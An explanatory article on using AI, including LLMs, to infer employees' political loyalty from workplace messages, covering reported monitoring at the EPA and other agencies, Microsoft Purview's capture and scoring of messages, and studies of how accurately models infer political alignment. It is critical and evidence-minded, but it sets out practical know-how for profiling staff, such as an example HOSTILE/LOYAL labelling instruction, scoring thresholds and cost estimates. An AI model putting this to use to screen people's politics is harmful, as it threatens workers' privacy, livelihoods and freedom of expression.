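# Automated Inference of Political Loyalty from Workplace Messages: Accuracy, Errors and Abuse

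## What loyalty inference is and where its use has been reported

Loyalty inference means guessing from a person's messages whether they support or oppose a leader, party, government or employer. Governments judged the loyalty of their staff long before computers, as the United States did under President Truman's loyalty program, but a human investigator can read only a limited number of letters. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, can follow plain-language instructions to label every email and chat in an organization.

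The best-known report of such a system is Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (April 8, 2025), which concerns the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team under Elon Musk. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees at the EPA had informed managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor communication software, including the chat and video-call program Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. They also said DOGE wanted to find staff whose work did not align with the administration's mission. A third source, familiar with the EPA, said, "We have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language."

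The sources relayed what appointees had told managers about a separate team's work, and Reuters did not describe any source as having seen the software. Reuters wrote that it could not independently confirm that the AI was in place. It described DOGE as "rolling out" the monitoring in one passage and "using" it in another, which leaves some doubt about whether the tool was already running. Another source said that DOGE had heavily used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, but Reuters could not establish what for.

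The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to Reuters. The EPA responded after publication, saying that it was looking at AI to improve "administrative efficiencies" and that it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE." This denial is narrow because it does not rule out scanning employees' chats for opinions, as long as the results are not used in personnel decisions made with DOGE.

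### Later accounts and the search for records

Within days, Berg and Gedeon published a second account, *Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, which drew on conversations with more than two dozen federal employees for the Guardian and the newsletter What A Day. One EPA employee told them that managers had warned staff at a Wednesday morning meeting that DOGE was using AI to scan agency communications for statements against Musk, DOGE or Trump. The meeting apparently took place the day after the Reuters story came out, and the managers may have been repeating the news, which weakens the account as corroboration.

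Berg and Gedeon also obtained an email from a manager at the Association of Clean Water Administrators, which brings state officials together with the EPA. The manager warned colleagues that someone was transcribing or monitoring all EPA phones, virtual meetings and calendar entries and feeding the results into "an AI tool." The manager did not know whether DOGE or the agency was responsible, and mentioned seeing an AI notetaker on one meeting's participant list. The notetaker may have been an ordinary feature of the meeting software. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that such assistants keep taking notes even when colleagues are only chatting. The EPA called the account fake news and said it was "not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings, or calendar entries." That statement did not mention emails or written chats, and the agency did not address the claim about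 an AI tool.

The report about the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is often cited alongside the one about the EPA but contains much less. A senior VA official warned employees by email that virtual meetings were being secretly recorded, and advised anyone unhappy with Trump's decisions to be careful about voicing opinions. Berg and Gedeon's description of the email does not mention AI, and the VA did not reply to them. Berg and Gedeon also report that a State Department employee supplied images of software that logged individual keystrokes, though the department denied monitoring anyone for loyalty. At the US Agency for International Development, they report, the acting administrator appeared in a group chat of more than 40 contractors, which is a case of a person reading messages and requires no AI. The White House said none of the story was true.

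These claims became stronger as others repeated them. Citing Reuters, Ivanova (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* that the technology was already in use at the EPA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, wrote on May 2 that the press had reported surveillance of workers at both the EPA and the VA for their sentiments toward Trump and Musk. For the VA, at least, the Guardian had reported only a warning about recorded meetings.

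EPIC had filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records, asking the EPA, the VA and DOGE who was carrying out the surveillance and with what systems. The watchdog American Oversight (2025) had already sent requests to the EPA, DOGE and the General Services Administration, the government's procurement agency, the day after the Reuters story. In March 2026 a third organization, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, or PEER (2026), asked the EPA for keyword alert lists, sentiment markers, any link between Grok and the agency's Teams system, and any dashboard that scored employees on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment." The request is not evidence that such a dashboard exists, but PEER also noted that the EPA had still not explained in detail how its AI systems were configured or whether they played a part in personnel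 decisions.

The use of AI to find disloyal language at the EPA remains unconfirmed as of December 2026. There is decent evidence that managers warned their staff about it, but only hearsay about the software itself.

The warnings themselves changed how some employees communicated. Two months before the Reuters story, CNN (2025) had spoken to more than a dozen federal employees who worried about surveillance by the new administration. One of them, in Nevada, avoided words in Teams that might stand out to a language model. Scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were keeping their meeting notes offline and posting a "clean version" without terms such as "climate change." Another worker asked, "Does the truth matter, if everyone believes it?" When people suspect their messages are being monitored, those messages become a poorer guide to what they think, whether or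 not anyone has installed the software.

### How it differs from ordinary monitoring

Federal employees have never had much privacy on their work devices. Just Security lists the usual reasons: agencies must retain records, comply with laws on access to information, and detect intelligence risks. Programs against "insider threats" grew under President Obama after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked government secrets. CNN found it unclear how much practices had changed since Trump's return. Sarah Block, an employment lawyer, told Ivanova that agencies may always have been able to read their employees' email, but her impression was that they had not been doing so.

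Loyalty inference differs from other reviews of workplace messages in what the reader is trying to find out. A security team wants to know whether someone copied files without permission. An investigator with a harassment complaint reads the messages that the complaint names, and a records officer looks for documents that the agency must keep by law. All of them can check their results against something that either happened or did not. Loyalty inference estimates an attitude, for which there may be no such check. It can use the same messages, however, so an employer that already stores every chat for its records would need little more than a new instruction to an LLM to begin inferring loyalty.

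Some recent federal programs are clearly ordinary monitoring, however unwelcome to staff, because they measure attendance. Wimbish (2026) found in spending disclosures that the Department of Agriculture had given the software company Palantir an initial $3.9 million for a tool to track employees' return to the office, under a contract that could grow to $13.3 million. The VA was looking for a way to count the daily occupancy of 311 administrative sites. These programs are far better documented than the EPA's alleged scanning.

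Some penalties for dissent involve no inference. YubaNet (2026) reported in May that the EPA was seeking to dismiss or suspend employees who had openly stated their views by signing a letter of protest against administration policies. Asking people directly about their views is not inference either. The government did this with a job-application question about advancing the president's agenda, which a federal judge put on hold in September 2026, according to Bracken (2026) in *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications*.

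Just Security notes that some commercial software is marketed as able to detect workers' sentiment and predict who will quit. This software is harder to classify. It meets the definition of loyalty inference above if it uses messages to judge a named person's attachment to the employer, even though no politician is involved. An average mood score for a department of 400 does not meet that definition.

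A classifier is any program that assigns a text or a person to one of a fixed set of labels. It may label the stance of a message, which means whether that text is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a politician or a policy. If an EPA chemist writes to a colleague that a new rule on solvents is a mistake, the stance of the message towards the rule is "against." It becomes loyalty inference when someone also concludes from the message that the chemist is hostile to the administration.

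### The intelligence agencies and China

A more ambitious plan surfaced in July 2025. Marcus writes in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies* that unnamed insiders described it to the Washington Post. They said a team under Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, was seeking emails and chat logs from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other services. According to the insiders, the team wanted to search the messages with AI tools for employees who opposed the administration's agenda, but had not yet obtained the data. Gabbard's spokesperson disputed the story.

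The team certainly existed, since Gabbard's office had announced it in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Establishes Task Force to Restore Trust in the Intelligence Community* (2025). Its brief included "rooting out" politicization, which is consistent with the alleged plan but does not prove it. Two weeks after the Post's story, six Democratic members of the House sent thirteen questions to the intelligence community's acting inspector general, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025). They asked, among other things, whether the team had obtained any messages and whether anyone had been disciplined as a result. The letter relies on the Post's reporting and adds no new evidence, so the case remains a disputed report of what the team intended to do. Marcus also describes a cruder case, in which more than 100 intelligence employees lost their jobs after the activist Christopher Rufo published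 logs of their conversations in official chatrooms.

Outside the United States, a much-cited claim comes from China. On June 30, 2022, the day before the Communist Party's anniversary, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center posted a short video about a device it presented as AI for "party-building." Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* reported that the post later disappeared from the social network Weibo, though a text summary survived on the Internet Archive. The Independent's *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty* described a system that analyzed facial expressions and brain waves, rather than messages, while party members received "thought and political education."

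The researchers seem to have measured attentiveness rather than loyalty. Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge 'Loyalty' of Party Members*, which summarizes a report in The Times of London, describes how attentive the members were and reports that 43 were monitored, all from the institute's own research team. A loyal member who was bored would presumably score poorly on such a test. The evidence is a developer's promotional claim about a trial on colleagues, and the claim was taken down after a public outcry. It suggests that somebody wanted such a device, but gives little reason to think that the device worked or that the party adopted it.

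### How to measure whether such a system works

Suppose an employer screens 100 people, and 10 of them (the true targets) really are hostile in whatever sense the employer has in mind. The system flags some people for attention. The numbers below are invented.

| | Truly hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

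The base rate is the share of true targets in the whole group, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true targets that the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true targets, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

The last two are easy to confuse. Fewer than half of the flags in this example are correct, but a manager who hears that the false-positive rate is 10% may well suppose that nine in ten are. The 10% applies to the 90 people who are not hostile, and they outnumber the targets nine to one.

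Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead too. The system in the table is right about 89 people. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 90, and useless. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

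The F1 score for the table is 2 × (0.80 × 0.47) / (0.80 + 0.47), or about 0.59. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, and the program that flags nobody gets 0. Many studies calculate F1 for each label and report the average. The "not hostile" label scores about 0.94 here, which raises the average to about 0.76 for the same 17 flags. On a test with two labels and equal numbers of each, guessing scores about 0.5.

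All of these measures except the base rate describe the system's verdicts, but calculating any of them requires knowing, independently of the software, who the 10 are. Badge records can provide that information for a program that predicts attendance. For hostility to a president, the obvious source is what people say about themselves, and employees who fear for their jobs have good reason not to disclose it. Neither Reuters nor the Guardian reported an accuracy figure for the tool at the EPA.

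## How messages are collected and turned into a score

Nobody has published a technical description of the tool that DOGE allegedly ran at the EPA. The closest guide is the documentation for products that employers already buy to read staff messages, especially Microsoft Purview, a set of compliance and security tools that covers email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft sells Purview for finding harassment, leaks and financial misconduct, and none of the ready-made message classifiers it lists is political. But collecting, labelling and counting messages works much the same way whatever the employer is looking for.

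Suppose the EPA chemist from the previous section sends a colleague this Teams message: "The solvent rule is a mistake. The White House clearly didn't ask anyone who has worked with the stuff."

### Capture and storage

Microsoft says its Purview Communication Compliance tool scans messages every hour. The hourly scan can cover the text of emails and Teams chats, transcripts of Teams meetings, and both sides of an employee's conversations with Copilot. Attachments and text inside images take about a day. The employer can include everyone or only selected staff.

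Employers can also collect the questions employees ask AI assistants, which employees may not think of as messages. When someone uses Copilot, Microsoft stores a copy of the prompt and response in a hidden folder in that person's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. An employer can also set up Microsoft Purview to capture what staff type into ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek. Robbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that the ordinary activity log records who used Copilot and when, but not the words, so an investigator has to search the mailbox for those. Microsoft also describes a policy with no conditions, which sends every Copilot prompt and response to a reviewer.

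There is stronger evidence that these capabilities exist than that employers use them against staff. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) wrote in September that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool.

Deleting a message may not remove it. In Microsoft's example of a 30-day retention rule, if an employee deletes a Copilot prompt after ten days, compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days are up, and usually for a few days more. If the employee leaves, the retained messages move to an inactive mailbox that remains searchable.

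When the system captures the chemist's remark, it adds a name, a recipient and a time, but loses the chemist's tone of voice and whatever the two colleagues had said in the corridor. Once the remark is stored, someone can search it months later to answer a question that nobody was asking when the chemist wrote it.

### Filtering

Most systems discard many messages before anyone judges their content. Microsoft's tool filters out newsletters and other bulk email by default, and an employer can limit reviewers to a random sample of the matching messages. The sample is set at 10% in the template for financial rules and 100% in the one for threats and harassment. Very short messages are also excluded. For the classifiers that run on LLMs, the documentation gives the minimum as three words in one place and five in another, so a one-word reply such as "Agreed" would be excluded either way.

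Filtering by keyword can separate a message from its conversation. Robbins notes that a keyword search returns only the items that contain the word, unless the investigator turns on an option that also returns the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each item. Without that option, the investigator might see the chemist's complaint but not the question that prompted it.

Purview's newer investigation product can also search by meaning. Microsoft's *Learn about AI analysis in Data Security Investigations* describes a model that breaks each document into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the investigator's query in the same way and returns the closest passages. In Microsoft's example, a drug company finds messages about vaccine trials that contain neither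 "vaccine" nor "trial." The federal worker in Nevada who avoided telltale words in Teams had a reasonable defense against a keyword list, but a much weaker one against this kind of search.

### Three ways to label a message

The oldest method is a keyword list. The employer chooses words or phrases, and the software marks any message that contains one. Purview requires exact matches and lets the employer upload its own list in any language. A list of "Trump," "Musk" and "DOGE" would miss the chemist's message but mark a neutral note that the Trump administration had moved a deadline. If the software ignored capitalization, it would also mark an email about musk, a fragrance ingredient that chemists might discuss. The method is cheap, and anyone can see why it marked a message.

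The second method is a classifier trained on labelled examples. People read thousands of messages and label each one, for example as "threat" or "not a threat." A program then adjusts its internal weights until its labels mostly match theirs. It scores each new message by how closely the message resembles the "threat" examples, and a cut-off turns the score into a label. The program can pick up combinations of words that nobody would think to put on a list, but it learns only the distinction that the labellers drew, in the kind of text they read. The monitoring company Aware says in a sales brochure that people labelled real workplace messages to train its sentiment model, and that rival models trained on tweets and Amazon reviews do far worse on office chat. Aware has a commercial interest in that comparison, but a model trained on product reviews would plausibly misread Teams messages.

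Microsoft says its commercial message classifiers detect threats, harassment, discrimination, profanity, corporate sabotage, money laundering, customer complaints and unauthorized disclosure, among other things. In 2022 it was also developing a "leavers" classifier to detect messages in which people say they intend to quit, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Purview's new classifiers detect sexual harassment and more in Teams*, but Microsoft's current list does not include it.

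Aware comes closer to measuring loyalty to an employer. Another of its brochures gives two examples of opinions about management: "This company initiative is poor and could use some work", which it labels negative sentiment, and a "toxic" version that contains an obscenity and calls for whoever was responsible to be fired. Large companies have bought such tools for different purposes. Delta told CNBC, for *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, that it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment as a form of feedback. AstraZeneca said that it used Aware's tool to retrieve records, but did not use its sentiment or toxicity analysis.

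The third method is to give an LLM a message with written instructions for labeling it. The model has already learned what criticism looks like from its general training, so the employer supplies a description instead of examples. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, told Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that LLMs can now detect how people feel about particular issues, how strongly they feel, and what they intend. That claim comes from someone whose company sells software for studying employees. The next section covers the separate question of how accurately text reveals political views.

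Some products that run on an LLM do not accept free-form instructions. Microsoft's LLM classifiers for chat have four fixed subjects: hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. But in its investigation product, Microsoft tells investigators to create a category by typing "a theme or area," and the AI sorts messages by relevance to it. The suggested themes include encryption keys and project code names, but the setup steps do not limit the theme to security.

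### What the instruction decides

Here is an invented instruction of the kind that an employer could give an LLM:

> Read this message from an employee. Is the sender hostile to the President? Answer HOSTILE or LOYAL.

It settles several questions the employer may not have thought about. The table shows how someone reading literally might label two messages under four versions of it. The labels are illustrations, not output from a real model.

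| Target | Allowed labels | The chemist's message | "Lunch at noon?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President | hostile, loyal | hostile | loyal |
| The President | hostile, loyal, unclear | unclear | unclear |
| The administration | hostile, loyal, unclear | hostile | unclear |
| The solvent rule | against, for, unclear | against | unclear |

The first version of the instruction permits only two answers, so every message has to count as evidence of loyalty or hostility. The chemist's message is labeled "hostile" because it criticizes the White House and contains nothing friendly. An invitation to lunch counts as evidence of loyalty only because nothing in it is hostile. If the instruction also permits "unclear," that label fits the chemist's message best, because someone can dislike how the White House handled one rule and still have voted for the President. Most office messages are unclear too.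 The employer still has to decide what to do with them, and sending them all to a reviewer would put nearly the whole workforce under review.

Changing the target from the President to the administration includes the chemist again, because the White House is part of the administration. The label is about as well founded as such labels get when the target is the solvent rule, but it records only the message's stance.

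The definitions in an instruction matter as much as the labels. Adding a sentence such as "Criticism of a policy does not count as hostility" would probably clear the chemist under every version that asks about hostility. Without it, whether such criticism counts depends on the model. The phrase a source gave Reuters, "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language," doesn't define what counts as language against either man. Someone can also rewrite an instruction from one day to the next, so that two chemists who sent the same sentence get different labels.

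### Why screening everyone became cheap

Before LLMs, building a classifier to detect hostility to a president would have required collecting suitable messages, paying people to label them, and hiring a specialist to train the program and check the results. Switching to a new target, such as a governor or a chief executive, meant repeating much of this work. With an LLM, a manager without specialist training can write the instruction in a sentence and change the target by replacing one word.

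Du, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Privacy* that an attacker could instruct an LLM to infer personal attributes from someone's public posts, and that such abilities substantially lower the barrier to large-scale attacks. An employer is better placed than such an attacker because it already has the private messages, with names attached.

By a rough calculation, processing messages with a small language model costs far less than paying people to read them. If an employer's 10,000 staff each send 40 messages a day, they send 400,000 in all. At ten seconds a message, people would need about 1,100 hours to read one day's messages, which is full-time work for nearly 140 of them. If each message and its instruction come to 250 tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers charge, the model would process 100 million tokens a day. At 50 cents per million tokens, that costs $50. The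 price is an assumption, but even at ten times as much, the bill would be less than the wages of a handful of readers.

Off-the-shelf products do not yet make it very easy to label every message politically. Microsoft advertises that Purview Data Security Investigations cuts investigations from weeks or months to hours (Athanasiou, 2026, *Microsoft Purview Data Security Investigations is now generally available*). But when the product sorts by category, it keeps only the most relevant passages, so it does not label every message or every employee. Its item-by-item examination covers fixed subjects such as passwords and personal data. An employer who wanted a political label on every message would probably have to export them all and run them through an LLM separately.

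With the old method, developers could hold back some of the labelled messages and use them to measure how often the classifier was wrong. An employer who skips the labelling saves money but can't measure errors this way.

### From labelled messages to a verdict on a person

To assess the chemist, the system has to combine the labels on individual messages, usually by counting them. By default, Microsoft's tool raises an alert after four matches within 60 minutes, and the employer can change both numbers. A separate link to Purview's insider-risk tool counts messages per person. If someone sends five messages within 24 hours that the classifiers mark as potentially threatening, harassing or discriminatory, that person automatically comes under policies that monitor their other activity for risks such as data leaks. Microsoft reasons that stress at work can precede sabotage or leaking.

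Other products weight the alerts. Proofpoint, a security company, calculates a risk score for each user from the last 31 days of alerts, counting 30 points for a critical alert, 15 for a high one, 5 for a medium one and 1 for a low one. According to Microsoft, Purview can also apply a "booster" to the score of someone it identifies as a potential high-impact user. The booster adds information about the person's position that did not come from the messages.

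Counting marked messages favors people who write little. If the software wrongly marks one message in a hundred as disloyal, an employee who sends 500 a month will collect about five marks, while a colleague with the same opinions who sends 50 will probably collect none. The total also doesn't show what the messages were about, so five complaints about one solvent rule count the same as five complaints about five different presidential decisions.

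Some employers may already combine messages with other personal data. Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off, according to *Human Resources Director*. A judge declined to halt the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions". The alleged scores measured productivity, not loyalty, but scoring loyalty also involves reducing many small records to one number.

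A threshold then determines which scores anyone reviews. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* explains that customers can raise or lower the volume of alerts, and that the tool combines each user's alerts into one. The number of suspects therefore depends partly on the customer's settings. A person who scores just above the threshold becomes a case, while someone who sent nearly the same messages may score just below it and go unnoticed.

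Products differ in what they show a manager. In Communication Compliance, Microsoft replaces names with pseudonyms by default to reduce bias, and requires a person to review a message before the employer acts on it. The reviewer can open the original, which restores some of the information that earlier steps removed. For longer messages, the reviewer can also read an AI summary written "in the context of classifier conditions that flagged the message" (Microsoft, *Describe Communication Compliance*). This summary may save time, but it presents the message as an example of what the reviewer is supposed to be checking for.

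The quality of human review depends on the reviewer. Illingworth recounts that after a single report of misuse at a call center in Dundee, the British telecoms company BT went through three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people. Both won claims for unfair dismissal. Although the managers had the messages, the judge found that they "had approached matters with a completely closed mind."

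## How accurately text reveals political views

Political alignment means the party or side a person would say they favor. Testing how often software guesses it correctly requires many writers whose side is already known, so most of the evidence comes from public forums, where such writers are common. On two of these forums, an LLM from 2024 chose correctly between two parties for between two-thirds and four-fifths of users. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for workplace messages.

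### The test on Debate.org and Reddit

The fullest recent test is in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, which Lee, Kim and colleagues published in March 2026. Their first group came from Debate.org, a site where pairs of users argued for and against a proposition. It consisted of the 3,511 users whose profiles named one of the two main parties, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. The team counted everything a user wrote in one debate as one text. Users who started a debate filed it under one of 23 categories, and the team treated "Politics" as political and the other 22, from religion to fashion, as non-political.

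Reddit users don't state a party, so the team inferred it from where they commented. It collected comments on the most popular posts in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and dropped anyone whose comments had a negative average score from other users' votes. It then sampled 1,000 people from each forum and gathered up to 100 of each person's recent comments from outside both forums. After cleaning, 1,992 users remained. Most Reddit comments are very short, so the team joined everything a user had written in one forum into a single text.

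Five of the authors checked the Reddit labels by hand. Each read 50 comments from the two partisan forums, along with the post titles, and guessed which side the writer was on. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. The models had to work without comments from these forums, so these figures are not a human score on the same test.

The team tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can run on their own computer. The instruction allowed two answers, "Republican" or "Democratic," and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5. There was no "unclear," so a comment about a guitar had to go to one party or the other. These are GPT-4o's F1 scores:

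| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A user, from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On an evenly split two-way test like this one, F1 is close to the share of correct answers, so GPT-4o classified roughly 65 in 100 single texts correctly on Debate.org, where guessing would get about 50. Even in its best result, for Reddit users judged on political texts, it misclassified about one person in six. Llama did worse on single texts, with an F1 of 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534 on Reddit, where it was barely better than guessing.

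Lee and colleagues also trained several older kinds of classifier on texts from the forums. On single non-political texts, the best of these scored 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 0.619 and 0.606, without any labelled examples to learn from. Its lead grew when the team combined each person's texts.

### Combining a person's texts

The team tried three ways of combining the labels on a person's texts into one label for that person. A majority vote counts each text equally. The confidence-weighted average counts Democratic as 0 and Republican as 1, weights each label by its confidence rating, and rounds the result. The maximum-confidence method finds the highest confidence rating among the person's texts and takes a vote among only the texts with that rating.

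Suppose the model labels four of the chemist's texts, the first three Democratic and the last Republican. The verdict then depends on the method and on the ratings (the numbers are invented):

| Method | Ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 4 | Ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Democrat (3 to 1) | Democrat (3 to 1) |
| Confidence-weighted average | Republican (4/7 = 0.57) | Democrat (4/10 = 0.40) |
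| Maximum confidence | Republican (one text) | Republican (one text) |

The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. It works because the confidence ratings help predict whether a label is correct. GPT-4o's labels were close to random on the texts it rated lowest, and scored above 0.8 on the texts it rated highest. A majority vote includes the near-random labels. Ignoring them made a large difference on Reddit, where most ratings were low. In a version of the test with extra filtering of political content, GPT-4o scored 0.578 on single non-political texts, 0.613 for users by majority vote, and 0.722 for users by maximum confidence.

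The drawback is that the method judges each person from very few texts. On Reddit it used an average of 2.4 of each person's 21 non-political texts, and on Debate.org 1.6 out of 5.4. If the model confidently misreads one of the texts it uses, the unused ones, about 19 per person on Reddit, can't offset the error.

Having more text to choose from seems to help, presumably because some of it is then more likely to be revealing. When the team scored users on a fifth of the data at a time, the Reddit result for non-political text was 0.689 instead of 0.799, probably because each user had fewer texts. This matters because employers may hold years of messages from each member of staff.

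### Which topics give people away

Politics was the most revealing category on both sites. On Debate.org, religion came close behind at 0.742, followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Economics and society were also among the more revealing categories, while sports, music, fashion and movies revealed much less. The ranking was fairly similar on the two sites, although entertainment topics revealed more on Reddit. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the Reddit comments are newer than the Debate.org texts, which date from 2007 to 2018, and lifestyle topics have become more political.

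Political views tended to be easier to infer from categories whose language resembled political language, and from those that shared many users with the politics section. Someone who often argues about taxes may well use the same vocabulary in a debate about vaccines.

Individual words show the same pattern. GPT-4o's average confidence was low for texts containing "penny," "foods," "space" or "car," and high for texts containing "tax," "abortion" or "climate." It was also high for "Tesla," "boomer" and "Taylor Swift," which are not explicitly political. Both parties used some of the most useful terms, such as "minimum wage," about equally, so the model must have been responding to what people said about these topics and not just to their mention.

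Some of the material classed as "non-political" was political, because the team sorted whole Reddit forums by their descriptions. The non-political group included r/worldnews, r/FOXNEWS, r/climateskeptics and r/MarchAgainstNazis. The team reran the test after using a trained classifier to remove texts that looked political, and GPT-4o's score for users fell to 0.670 on Debate.org and, as noted above, to 0.722 on Reddit. The classifier was unreliable on Reddit, with an F1 score of 0.673, so some political texts probably remained. The lower scores are the better guide to what ordinary conversation reveals, though they may still be a little high.

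### What happens when "neither" is a possible answer

A sensible system would have to recognize the many office messages that have no political content. Tests with a middle category give some idea of how hard this is.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models to classify news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. Unlike Lee's task, this one rates a piece of content rather than its author. Given only the titles, GPT-4o correctly classified 64% of the videos, and 69% and 50% of the articles in two human-labelled collections. Guessing would be right about a third of the time when the three labels are equally common.

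The scores rose a great deal when the model was also told who had published each item. With the publisher's name and 12 worked examples, GPT-4o reached 74% on the videos and 87% on both sets of articles. On one set of articles it reached 88% from the publisher's name alone, so it was relying on the outlet's reputation. Haroon and colleagues also looked separately at 21 non-conservative videos from conservative outlets. GPT-4o classified about 45% of these correctly from the title, and none when it was also given the outlet's name.

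The problem was clearest with non-political content. GPT-4o was instructed to label titles without ideological content as neutral, and at first it did so with "The yule log Christmas tradition." When told that the video came from Fox News, it changed the label to conservative. Such changes tended to raise its score, because the answer key rated each video by the politics of the people who shared it on Twitter, so even a video with no political content could count as conservative. An employer who tells the model which office a message came from, or whom the sender once worked for, gives it the same kind of hint and could easily mistake the resulting label for something the model found in the message.

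Moderates are also hard to classify. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,384 people who had given their Twitter usernames and political views in a survey. The models received only the usernames and had to look up the accounts themselves. They inferred political views less accurately than age, gender or social class, the other traits tested. Choosing from three possible answers on politics, GPT-4o was right more than half the time and OpenAI's o3 less than half.

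Alizadeh and colleagues may be too generous in regarding any result above 50% as far better than chance. They merged "somewhat liberal," "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into a single middle group. If that group was as large as its breadth suggests, a program that always answered "moderate" might have done just as well.

In a third test, some of the models may have declined to guess. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could tell left-wing from right-wing users of politics.com, an old political forum, using the users' own descriptions of their politics as the answer key. From a single post, accuracy ran from 34% to 42.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between the two. However, the instruction also allowed "unknown," which was always wrong because the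 test included only users on the left or the right. The low scores probably mean that the models often chose it. If so, models that are free to abstain will often do so when given only one post, even from a forum devoted to politics.

Accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74% when the models also received a user profile that an LLM had written from the person's earlier posts. The profile included an estimate of the user's leaning, so the second model's predictions partly repeated the first's. Ten to twenty well-chosen posts produced most of the gain. An employer would have that much text from almost anyone, but it might contain nothing political.

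### Would it work on office messages?

Past studies have overestimated how accurately software can infer political views. By 2012, several papers had reported that it could tell Republicans from Democrats on Twitter with more than 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that this result depended on which users had been tested. They ran a standard classifier of the time on three groups, and it correctly classified 91% of politicians, 84% of people who stated their politics in their profiles, and 68% of people who sometimes mentioned politics but did not declare a side.

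Even the last figure overstates how well the method works. In that group, 157 of the 262 people were Democrats, so a program that always answered "Democrat" would have been right about 60% of the time. The group was also not typical of users. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 randomly chosen Americans, and only about 3% had tweeted enough about politics for human readers to agree on a label. The test did not measure accuracy for the other 97%.

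Cohen and Ruths also found that classifiers trained on one group were only 54% to 72% accurate when tested on another. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts (2025)* addresses a similar concern, that such programs lose much of their precision on styles or periods they were not trained on. LLMs should have less of this problem, since nobody trains them on one narrow collection of tweets. But their measured accuracy also depends on whom researchers test.

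Lee and colleagues studied Debate.org users who had stated an affiliation with one of the two parties, roughly 8% of the site's debaters. Their Reddit users had all commented in a partisan forum and been well received there. The requirement to be well received made little difference, because few users failed it and GPT-4o did about equally well on people with low and high comment scores. Requiring users to have commented in r/Conservative or r/democrats at all was a much stronger filter. Lee and colleagues warn that their subjects were more willing than average to show their politics, and that the results may not carry over to the wider population.

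Leaving out independents also makes accuracy scores look better. In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 30 are Republicans, 30 are Democrats and 40 favor neither party. A system that must label everyone a Republican or a Democrat, and is right about 80% of partisans, gets 48 of the 60 partisans right. It gets all 40 independents wrong because neither label fits them, so its accuracy for the whole office is 48%.

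The topics people write about are also weaker evidence of their views at work than on a forum. Someone who brings up the climate on a forum has chosen to, which is some evidence of what they think. An EPA scientist may write "climate" 30 times a day because it is in the title of the project. Staff who suspect that someone is watching may also avoid the word, as some federal employees told CNN they were doing. The forum texts were also longer than most chat messages. Lee and colleagues discarded Reddit comments of fewer than ten tokens and joined the rest together, but office chat consists largely of messages that short.

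However, an employer has far more text per person than any of these researchers did, and the maximum-confidence method needs only one or two revealing messages. A person who sends 10,000 messages a year may well let slip something about an election. Accuracy could therefore approach the forum results for talkative employees with strong views, but there is little reason to expect much better than guessing for the many who keep politics out of their messages.

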